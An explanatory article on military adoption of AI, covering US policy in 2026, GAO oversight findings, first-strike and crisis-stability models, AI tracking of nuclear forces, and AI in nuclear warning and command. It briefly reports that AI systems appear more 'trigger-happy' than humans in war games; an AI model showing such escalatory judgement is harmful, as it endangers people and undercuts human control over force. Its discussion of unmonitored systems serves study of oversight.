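# Strategic stability and human control in military adoption of artificial intelligence

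## What armed forces are adopting and what researchers ask about it

Military artificial intelligence is the use of computer systems by armed forces for work that once required human perception or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in a satellite image, ranking possible targets, steering a drone or drafting a plan. Armed forces have automated parts of this work for decades. Progress in commercial AI since the 2010s has made such systems cheaper and more capable, and the United States, China and Russia all treat them as a national priority. Alongside the military programmes, a body of research has developed in security studies, law, engineering and political theory. Much of it concerns strategic stability and human control. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states feel no pressure to start or escalate a war they do not want. Human control is the general term for the human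 role in the use of force.

### Four uses

In surveillance and target recognition, software searches video, images or signals for objects of military interest. The American Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 project to have software flag vehicles and buildings in drone footage. It is still running, according to a Pentagon notice in Soldier Systems (2026) that lists it among the programmes the department's new Super Intelligence Office supports.

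A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. According to Outlook India, Israel's military has said that its data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that officers still approve each target before a commander decides whether to strike.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Such weapons are older than modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, has an automatic mode in which the radar finds an incoming missile, the computer assesses the threat and the gun fires. Cheap drones may now do something similar against objects on the ground. Investigators believe a Russian drone did so at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

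The newest military use of AI is planning and advice by language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions. The Pentagon has offered commercial models to its staff through the GenAI.mil platform since December 2025. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the platform had 80,000 users in that first month and 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. These are the department's own figures and count people rather than tasks. Michael gave a clerical example, also reported by Fortune (2026), in which a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time took five.

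### Basic concepts

Most current systems use machine learning. Instead of writing rules, as in older software, programmers supply examples, such as a hundred thousand images labelled "tank" or "not a tank". The program predicts a label for each image, compares it with the correct one and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds it can give a new image a score, such as 0.92 for "tank". That score is a statistical estimate, and it becomes less reliable the less the new image resembles the examples. Fog, camouflage or a type of vehicle missing from the examples can result in a high score for the wrong label.

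Military scholars disagree about how much military AI matters. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, describe one camp that expects algorithms to take a larger part in operational planning and perhaps in command. Another considers present systems too unreliable and "brittle" for anything beyond monitoring data streams and operating semi-autonomous drones under human supervision.

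The most commonly used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Outlook India reports that it covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose its targets and use force against them without further human action. Sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares the reading with a stored target profile. The person who activates it may therefore know what kind of object it will hit, but not which one or when.

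The definition depends on what the weapon does, so a drone that uses AI only to navigate through jamming does not meet it. As Ukraine's defence ministry describes it, a new Ukrainian interceptor drone does not meet the definition either, because the drone guides itself to the target only after its operator has selected the incoming aircraft and ordered the engagement.

Officers and diplomats often use three labels to describe human control over a weapon system. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene once it is running. The labels have no agreed legal standing, and they leave out how much time and information the person has, so a supervisor with two seconds to object still counts as "on the loop".

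Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making its expected losses greater than its expected gain. In the simplest model, an attacker hopes to gain *G* and expects retaliation with probability *p*, which would inflict losses *C*. It holds back as long as *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect that ability by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them on trucks, which keeps *p* high even after a successful first attack. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, through more destructive weapons, new kinds of targets or more countries. Leaders may choose to escalate, but escalation can also begin with a misread signal or a malfunction.

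### Adoption in late 2026

The United States publishes more about its military AI programmes than its rivals do. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven leading projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Most such agents run on language models, so the project would extend the use of those models well beyond writing reports.

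Hegseth also directed that new commercial models reach military users within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed test and evaluation and certification among the areas to clear of "blockers". "We must accept", he wrote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what a system does and what people intend it to do. The military departments followed with their own plans. The Department of the Air Force announced data and AI strategies in April (*DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*), and the U.S. Navy has adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" fleet.

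On 5 June President Trump gave similar instructions to the whole national security apparatus, including the intelligence agencies, in the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. They must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or alter, without the government's knowledge and approval, a system on which troops depend. But Trump also required testing, held commanders accountable for lawful use, and ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons be updated within 90 days. The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct them where necessary.

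Trump revoked certain Biden-era restrictions in the same memorandum, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

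The largest organisational change came on 30 September, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), it will have powers like those of an armed service and will spread autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. The command does not exist yet, and an interim effort, Project Agincourt, will spend the next year preparing for it. Hegseth wants to test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

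New commands are rare. The last was Space Command in 2019, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Hegseth based his case for faster adaptation on that war. Two weeks after the Reuters report, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would also set up a component command.

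Oversight has moved more slowly. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of how the department applies its 2021 guidelines, six tenets for responsible AI that include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The tenets are not rules, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that they appear in a memo, not a department instruction.

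GAO staff surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and improve tactical decisions. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

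The ten cases cannot be used to estimate a rate for the three hundred. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes them as "selected use cases", officials supplied the answers themselves, and some of the projects were at an early stage. That six teams had identified risks is not in itself a bad sign, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a system that nobody monitors in use cannot be corrected and so does not meet the June memorandum's definition of controllability.

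The office responsible for helping project teams with such matters had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April, and that the council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

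In arguing for speed, Hegseth treats safeguards of this kind largely as a source of delay. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagreed in the Military Times article, arguing that responsible AI and operationally effective AI are the same thing because operators learn through testing where a system stops working. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since Hegseth also wants constant field trials, but they differ on whether a system should pass its tests before or after troops begin to rely on it.

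The public record on China and Russia consists mostly of strategies and professional debate. Puranen and Kukkola studied military journals, books and official documents from 2014 to October 2024. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. Its government made AI a priority of the state arms programme in 2021, and its defence ministry adopted a concept for the military use of AI in 2022. China's 2017 national plan sets a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. The plan also promotes "military-civil fusion", the pooling of civilian and military resources, but does not detail applications. China has published no strategy specifically for military AI, though its 2015 and 2019 military strategies forecast a shift from "informatised" warfare, which relies on information networks, to "intelligentised" warfare.

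Such texts are better evidence of what officers expect than of what their units possess. Puranen and Kukkola warn that Russian debates do not entirely match how the armed forces prepare; while theorists wrote about winning through information superiority, the military went on planning for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence. Outsiders also have little means of checking how Chinese units apply their defence ministry's March 2026 statement that weapons must remain under human control.

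British officials were considering in mid-2026 whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. One official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The officials were unnamed and had not reached a decision, but the discussion shows that officials outside Washington also worry about being the slower side.

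### The research questions

Researchers ask three main questions about these developments. Does AI make a state more likely to strike first in a crisis, for fear of what will happen to its forces if it waits? Do drones, sensors and faster planning upset the balance between non-nuclear forces, so that one side expects a quick or easy victory? And do people still control the use of force when software finds, recommends or attacks the target?

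A single decision can bear on all of these. Suppose a government believes that its rival will soon detect and attack targets within minutes. The slowest step in the government's own process is often the officer who must approve an attack, so it removes that step or leaves the officer a few seconds. It gains speed and, if the rival cannot match it, perhaps a military advantage. But it may lose control, because the officer might have noticed that an alarm was false or a target was wrong. It may also weaken stability, because the rival now faces a force that can fire before the two governments can talk, which gives the rival a reason to automate as well or to attack earlier.

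Each step of that argument is open to dispute. Faster analysis might give a commander more time to think. A tired officer may catch fewer errors than the argument's proponents assume. A government could also confine automation to defences against incoming missiles, where the risk to civilians is smaller. The strength of the argument depends on which task a state automates and how much of the change its rival can see.

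## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

A government that fears an attack may attack first, even if it would much rather avoid war. American strategists worked out the theory of this problem in the 1950s, and current arguments about AI and nuclear war still build on it.

### What strategic stability covers

Strategic stability has two classic parts. Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis would gain enough from striking first to be drawn into war. Arms-race stability concerns peacetime. According to the 2020 article *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, it can emerge when neither rival has an exploitable advantage in the number or quality of its forces, so neither has much reason to build more. A measure can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken the other. For example, putting missiles on trucks improves crisis stability by making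 a surprise attack on them harder, but the rival may respond by building more satellites and missiles.

First-strike stability overlaps heavily with crisis stability, since both depend on what a government expects to gain by striking first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines it as a situation in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. The paper compares how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked being struck first, and it treats this as a more demanding test than deterrence. A state that can retaliate may deter an attack in ordinary times but still be attacked in a crisis if its rival comes to believe that war is coming regardless.

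Authors disagree about how broadly to define strategic stability. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, starts from first-strike stability and widens it to any stable balance of capabilities and intentions, in which war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it. The broadest definition that the 2020 article describes requires that rivals have no significant incentive for provocative behaviour of any kind. If a state sent small autonomous drones into a neighbour's airspace every night to wear down its resolve, that would already be instability in the broadest sense, but it would threaten first-strike stability only if it gave one of the two states a reason to attack first. So the claim that AI undermines strategic stability can be true in one sense and false in another, and authors do not always specify which they mean.

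### The first-strike threshold

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its standard form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; reissued as Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Either may then fire in self-defence, even if the other only wanted to defend himself.

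A simple rule describes when fear of this kind is enough. Suppose a government in a crisis can either strike now or wait. Let *P* be the value it places on peace, *F* the value of striking first and *S* the value of being struck first, and let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the enemy will attack. If it strikes, it gets *F*. If it waits, it gets *S* with probability *p* and *P* with probability 1 − *p*. Striking looks better when

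*F* > (1 − *p*) × *P* + *p* × *S*,

which, after rearranging, is the same as

*p* > (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*).

The right-hand side is the first-strike threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. The threshold is 60/100, or 0.6, so the government attacks only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If better tracking of the enemy's missiles would let a first strike destroy more of them, retaliation would hurt less, and *F* might rise from −60 to −30. The threshold would then fall to 0.3. The government would still prefer peace, but it would attack if it thought an enemy attack was more than 30 per cent likely.

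If striking first is no better than being struck first, the threshold is 1, and even a near-certain attack gives the government no reason to pre-empt. A secure second-strike capability is supposed to achieve this. If *F* is higher than *P*, the threshold is below zero, and the government attacks even when it does not fear being attacked, which is aggression.

Schelling stated a more general version of the rule in a footnote. A player should wait as long as the odds of an enemy attack are lower than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. In the first example, these losses are 60 and 40, so the critical odds are 60 to 40, again a probability of 0.6. The rule above is the special case in which a first strike is worth the same whether or not the enemy was about to attack. This is a simplification, because missiles that the enemy is about to launch are harder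 to destroy on the ground.

### How one side's fear feeds the other's

Schelling asked whether such fears multiply, with each side more frightened because the other is frightened. In his first model they do not. Each player gets 1 for peace, 0 if both attack, 0.5 for attacking alone and −0.5 for being the victim. Each also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. If that chance is 0.2 for both, waiting has an expected value of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. At 0.8 for both, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. If the chance is 0.8 for one player and 0.2 for the other, the player with the 0.2 chance attacks in self-defence, and its opponent, expecting this, attacks too.

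In this model, the danger either stays at its initial level or jumps to certainty, and with these values the jump comes at 0.5. Two calculating governments that know each other's basic risk do not reason themselves into war by considering once more what the other thinks.

In Schelling's model, the spiral appears when fear changes the likelihood of an attack, but not when each player works out the best choice and sticks to it. A nervous householder is a little more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and becomes nervous himself, and so on. Schelling found a mechanical version of this spiral in warning systems. A government that fears attack can tell its officers to react to weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm. Its rival is then in greater danger and may make its own system more sensitive too. Each side responds sensibly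 to the other, but both end up worse off than if they had agreed to make their systems less sensitive.

The earlier numbers illustrate how better tracking can feed such a spiral. States A and B both have a threshold of 0.6, and each puts the chance of an attack by the other at 0.2. A then improves its tracking, and its threshold falls to 0.3. B's threshold falls too, even though its own capabilities haven't changed, because an attack by A would now destroy more of B's forces. If B's value for being struck first drops from −100 to −130, its threshold falls to about 0.46. Both states still wait at this point. But B is worried about its missiles, so it moves them out of their garrisons and puts the crews on alert. A cannot tell this from preparation for an attack and raises its estimate from 0.2 to 0.35. A would have tolerated the alert under its old threshold, but 0.35 is above its new one,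 so it strikes.

Schelling concluded from his models that a state may benefit from limiting its own ability to achieve surprise, or even from paying for its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. The enemy has to be able to see the limit, which is harder with tracking software than with missiles or bombers. A state can let inspectors watch it cut up a bomber, but it would have a hard time proving that it does not run a certain program on its satellite images. Schelling noted the same difficulty with agreements to make warning systems less sensitive, because much depends on how officers will interpret the evidence, which an inspector cannot observe.

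### Ways out of a crisis

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argued that theorists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages. He studied games that are completely stable even though striking first carries an advantage, and he identified four general conditions that ensure this stability. In his account, stability depends on several factors acting together, including the first-strike advantage.

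This can happen when a government can bargain its way out. The threshold rule gives a frightened government two options, but in a real crisis it can also withdraw, give up the disputed point or accept a mediator's terms. Suppose each of these has a payoff of −20. With *F* at −60, or even −30, the government does better to concede than to strike, however sure it is that an attack is coming. A first strike would tempt it only if *F* were above −20. But conceding has to end the danger. If the advantage of going first is very large, the rival cannot credibly promise to hold back once it has what it asked for, and a government that doubts the promise may see no way out.

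Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter first published in a 1990 book, also gives a numerical condition for stability. In his class of games, a crisis among *M* nuclear superpowers is completely stable if the threshold for a first strike is above (*M* − 1)/*M*, which is one half for two powers. The reasoning is roughly that A strikes only if it thinks B will go first with a probability above one half, and B strikes only if it thinks the same about A. They cannot both be right, because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The state whose fear is unfounded has no reason to strike, so its rival has nothing to pre-empt.

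By this measure, the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 in the example matters a good deal because it takes the pair below Powell's line. Below the line the guarantee no longer holds, though war does not necessarily follow. The line is also higher with more players. In a crisis among three superpowers, such as the United States, Russia and a China with a much larger arsenal, it would be at two thirds, so a threshold of 0.6 would no longer be enough. The intuition also depends on governments' fears matching the real odds, which are hard for frightened people to judge in little time.

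Crisis instability may prevent some wars. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models two states whose incentive to strike first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. In the model, when one state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, the probability of a conventional war between them drops dramatically, because both can see that such a war might turn nuclear. Schelling had made a similar point about threats that leave something to chance. A threat to tip over a boat with both people in it is hard to believe, but if the person making the threat starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to give in.

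In Trager's result, states fight fewer conventional wars, but the wars that do break out are more likely to become nuclear, so it would be odd to read the result as an argument for making nuclear forces vulnerable. The result shows that a technology can be bad for crisis stability and still reduce the number of crises, so a count of crises would be a poor measure of its effect.

### Whether AI can expose hidden nuclear forces

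The main argument that AI threatens crisis stability is an argument about *F*. Second-strike forces depend largely on staying hidden, and AI is good at finding things. For this to tempt anyone into a first strike, four things have to be true:

- AI can find mobile launchers and submarines.
- It can follow them continuously.
- Strikes can reach them before they get away.
- Leaders would trust the result enough to act on it.

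The case that AI can help find launchers on land is fairly strong. Drones can watch an area for long periods, and software can combine their video with satellite images and intercepted signals faster than analysts can. The 2020 article adds that deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks, may overcome the main technical barriers to tracking nuclear forces, including processing images and estimating speeds. Zachary Davis of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was slightly more cautious. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019) that AI is a great advance in finding needles in haystacks of data "as long as you know what you are looking for".

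Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers on roads that also carry 100,000 lorries. An image classifier recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers. Only 95 of the 1,095 vehicles it flags are launchers, so an attacker that fired at every flagged vehicle would waste most of its weapons on lorries. Combining sources helps greatly. If a second sensor with the same error rates checks the flagged vehicles, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, the list shrinks to about 90 launchers and 10 lorries. But the list now omits about ten launchers, and the calculation fails if a good decoy fools both sensors.

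The country with the launchers can use AI too. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises the argument of Edward Geist, who expects AI to make military deception more effective. AI would then be a "fog of war machine" that protects nuclear deterrence rather than weakening it.

A laboratory experiment also suggests that uncertainty about an opponent's forces can deter attack. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports a game in which pairs of participants earned money over several rounds. Both could buy weapons, and the player with more could pay to strike, which wiped out almost all of the victim's future earnings. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's stocks. The comparison with nuclear forces is loose, because the game hid the number of weapons, whereas moving missiles by truck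 hides their location, and a player who was struck could not retaliate.

Finding submarines is harder. Optimists expect fixed sensors and underwater drones in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to report missile submarines as they pass. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean programme aimed to build datasets of ocean conditions and train software that tracks better than people do. According to the 2020 article, some experts think such methods could make deterrence at sea almost obsolete, while others call this premature because underwater conditions are complex and autonomous vehicles lack the power to travel far.

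Horowitz is sceptical that underwater drones will be able to find submarines. A drone has to be quiet and persistent, but it is small and has little power, and the physics of undersea communication limits what it can report in real time. Even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, he thinks the search would need so many sensors that it would take advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI. Most of these obstacles lie outside software, so rapid progress in AI would not remove them unless it also sped up the engineering of batteries and sensors.

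On land too, continuous tracking is a stricter requirement than detection. An attacker trying to disarm its enemy must know where all the launchers are at the same moment, possibly across a very large country. It must then pass their positions to its weapons, launch the weapons and hit the launchers, which, as Horowitz points out, will have moved in the meantime. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads limit where it can go, and a weapon that receives new positions in flight could follow it. But the tracking and communications would then have to work until the last minute, while the enemy tries to disrupt both.

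Small chances of failure also add up across launchers. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding, following and destroying each of 20 launchers, and that these chances are independent. On average two launchers survive, and the chance that none does is only 12 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives and can destroy a city. Missile defences, which Davis mentions, could change this calculation by shooting down whatever the first strike misses. Good tracking and good defences together would raise *F* more than either alone. Arsenal size matters too, so the argument is more plausible when the target is a state with a few dozen launchers than when it is Russia.

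Horowitz thinks so many things could go wrong with such a system that an attacker would probably hesitate to trust it. That seems right for a calm, well-informed leader. But people tend to overrate new technologies early on, as Horowitz himself says, and the leader would be relying on software that nobody has tested in a nuclear war.

A defender can fear a disarming strike, however, without proof that it would work. The 2020 article makes this point about China and Russia, whose strategists tend to read hostile intent into American capabilities. Even modest improvements in American tracking could increase their distrust, whether or not a disarming strike ever becomes possible. In the threshold rule, the defender's estimate *p* can rise while the attacker's *F* stays the same. This is the strongest part of the argument, because sceptics usually try to show that the oceans will stay opaque,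 which does not help much if a government believes otherwise.

It is less clear what such a government would do. A small nuclear power gains little from striking the United States first, because the American reply would destroy it anyway. Its *F* therefore stays close to its *S*, and its threshold close to 1. It is more likely to disperse its missiles, put them on alert or let lower-ranking commanders launch them. These steps make its retaliation more certain, but they increase the risk of an accident, and the other side may misread them, as with the alert in the earlier example. Horowitz suggests that states that feel very vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces.

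Hardly any of this rests on direct evidence. Horowitz says researchers lack the evidence for an empirical assessment, and the 2020 article describes the debate as largely theoretical and speculative. For now, the sceptics have the stronger technical argument, especially at sea. But Horowitz concedes that the risks will be greater if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

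### Preventive war and superintelligence

A government launches a pre-emptive strike because it believes an attack is about to come. It starts a preventive war because power is shifting and it would rather fight now than later, when it expects to be much weaker, even though it does not expect an attack within the year. Writers do not always distinguish the two. Horowitz, for example, defines first-strike stability as the absence of pressure for a "preventive" strike and then discusses pre-emptive ones.

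The difference matters because the remedies differ. A hotline or a delay in a crisis can show a government that no attack is coming, which removes the reason for pre-emption, but it does nothing about a rival's growing strength. Suppose again that striking now is worth −30. The government expects a future worth −80 if the rival completes a certain weapon, and 0 if the rival fails and nothing changes. Attacking now looks better if the rival's chance of success is above 30/80, or 37.5 per cent, even if the chance of an attack today is zero.

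Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Lonergan's summary, they hold that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. A state that expects superintelligence to let its rival find all its submarines or disable all its command systems has a motive to act before it loses its second-strike capability. To avoid this, the three propose "mutually-assured AI malfunction". The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to disable a rival's AI projects rather than destroy its cities.

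Lonergan, who teaches at Columbia University, doubts that states could deter the development of superintelligence. A deterrent threat has to specify what the other side must not do, and nobody can yet describe a future superintelligence in enough detail for that, or name reliable signs that a rival is close to having one. She also questions the assumptions that there is a clear threshold to cross and that a state which develops the technology will manage to build it into its armed forces. If everyone agrees that superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage, there may be no threat large enough to make a state give it up. She thinks it is more realistic to deter particular uses of military AI in particular situations.

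Some of her objections ease the fear of preventive war more than others. The gap between developing a technology and using it is the most reassuring, because it gives a worried rival time to respond in other ways. Pete Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board suggests that the Pentagon also sees that gap as wide. The lack of reliable signs is more ambiguous. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is may wait for better information, or it may attack too early on the basis of a bad indicator. If threats cannot stop a state from pursuing superintelligence, that undermines deterrence but hardly makes an attack less likely, because a government that has given up on threats may see force as the only option left.

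Lonergan accepts that a state could influence a rival by credibly threatening what AI development depends on, such as data centres, their energy supply and access to advanced chips. This is the most practical part of the proposal, since data centres are large and do not move, which makes them much easier to find than missile-carrying trucks and submarines. However, private companies own many data centres, and Lonergan notes that a state may then be trying to deter a firm whose interests differ from its government's.

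An attack on data centres would also be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Its government would have to decide within hours whether the strike was the whole operation or the start of a larger attack on its missiles, and its estimate of *p* would rise sharply as it decided. A preventive strike on a computing facility, even one intended to be limited, could therefore create a crisis in which governments begin to consider pre-emption.

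## AI in nuclear warning and command

A government's fear of nuclear attack depends partly on what its warning system reports. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from a submarine may take much less. In that time, sensors have to detect the launch, officers have to judge whether it is real, and a leader has to decide whether to launch on warning, before the enemy missiles land, or wait. Launching on warning saves weapons the attack might destroy, but it could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. Waiting avoids that mistake, but retaliation then depends on enough weapons and commanders surviving.

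### From sensor to launch order

States have automated parts of nuclear warning and command since the 1960s. Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and radars then track the missiles in flight. Computers filter the signals and raise an alarm when the signals match a programmed pattern. A machine-learning system could instead learn the pattern from examples, combine data from several kinds of sensor, and report sooner. Its errors would be missed attacks or false alarms.

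Officers then compare the alarm with other sensors and with what they know about the political situation. AI could gather intelligence for them and score how credible the alarm is. A wrong score is most dangerous when the officers accept it without checking, because the leader then hears an error that people seem to have confirmed. The state may also have cut the number of officers because the software had worked well for years.

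Staff use computers to prepare strike options in advance for the leader's decision. Language models could add predictions of how the enemy would respond to each option. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that the Pentagon should use them to understand how a conflict might escalate, but he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. If a model wrongly predicted that the enemy would back down, a limited nuclear strike could look safer than it was. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes AI systems as more "trigger-happy" than humans in war games.

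The order then has to reach the crews. In the American Emergency Action Message system, a person had to start the process, but the system delivered the launch order to commanders in the field automatically. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions that AI might search a state's own command network for vulnerabilities. If the AI missed one, an attacker could use it to block a genuine order or perhaps insert a false one.

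The bomber and submarine crews who fire nuclear weapons can question an order or report a fault. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait for years off an enemy coast, although *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that experts dispute how close it is to deployment. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. A drone that stays out for months could make retaliation more certain for a state with few weapons, but if it malfunctions in a crisis, there is no crew on board to correct it.

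### The 1983 alarm and Perimeter

Two Soviet cases come up in almost every discussion of nuclear automation, though neither involved machine learning.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later said that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with so few.

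Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is a guess about what others would have done, since his superiors would also have had to believe the alarm and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a launch. It is clearer that Petrov caught the error by using his knowledge of American strategy, which was not among the inputs to the Oko satellite system. An AI system could use more kinds of information than Oko did, but its designers would have to think of including them.

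The second case is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone activated the system, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

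Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and it is uncertain whether Russia still runs some form of it. Horowitz, following most accounts, describes a system that gave launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that sent them the order to launch. That seems to leave less room for human judgement than a system that gives an official in a bunker the authority to launch but no order to do so.

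A system like Perimeter could make a crisis safer in one respect, because a leader who is confident of retaliation even after his own death has less reason to launch on warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needed a dead hand of its own, because faster and stealthier missiles leave less time to respond. But Perimeter's tests can give the wrong answer, because a nuclear accident at a base during a communications failure would produce sensor readings much like those from an attack that had killed the leadership.

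### How much an alarm proves

Even an excellent warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Take an invented system that checks its sensors once a minute, gives one false alarm per million checks and never misses a real attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system gives about 0.53 false alarms a year, or one every two years. The probability that a given alarm is real is

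0.001 / (0.001 + 0.53) ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2 per cent.

Now suppose that AI makes false alarms 100 times rarer, so that the system gives one about every 190 years. The chance that an alarm is real is still only about 16 per cent, so the officer on duty should think it is probably false. That may be harder than with the old system, because officers would no longer learn to doubt alarms by seeing a false one every two years.

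With the same error rates, an alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If the chance of an attack within the next week is 1 in 100, an alarm from the old system that week has about a 50 per cent chance of being real, and one from the improved system about 99 per cent. Better software could therefore help a great deal, provided it makes no more mistakes in a crisis than in ordinary times. That is doubtful, because both sides will be moving forces, testing communications and perhaps jamming each other's sensors.

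Engineers would also struggle to prove that the improved system is as good as they think, because they would have to run it for about 190 years to expect a single false alarm. They would instead test it on recordings and simulations, which may share the weaknesses of its training data.

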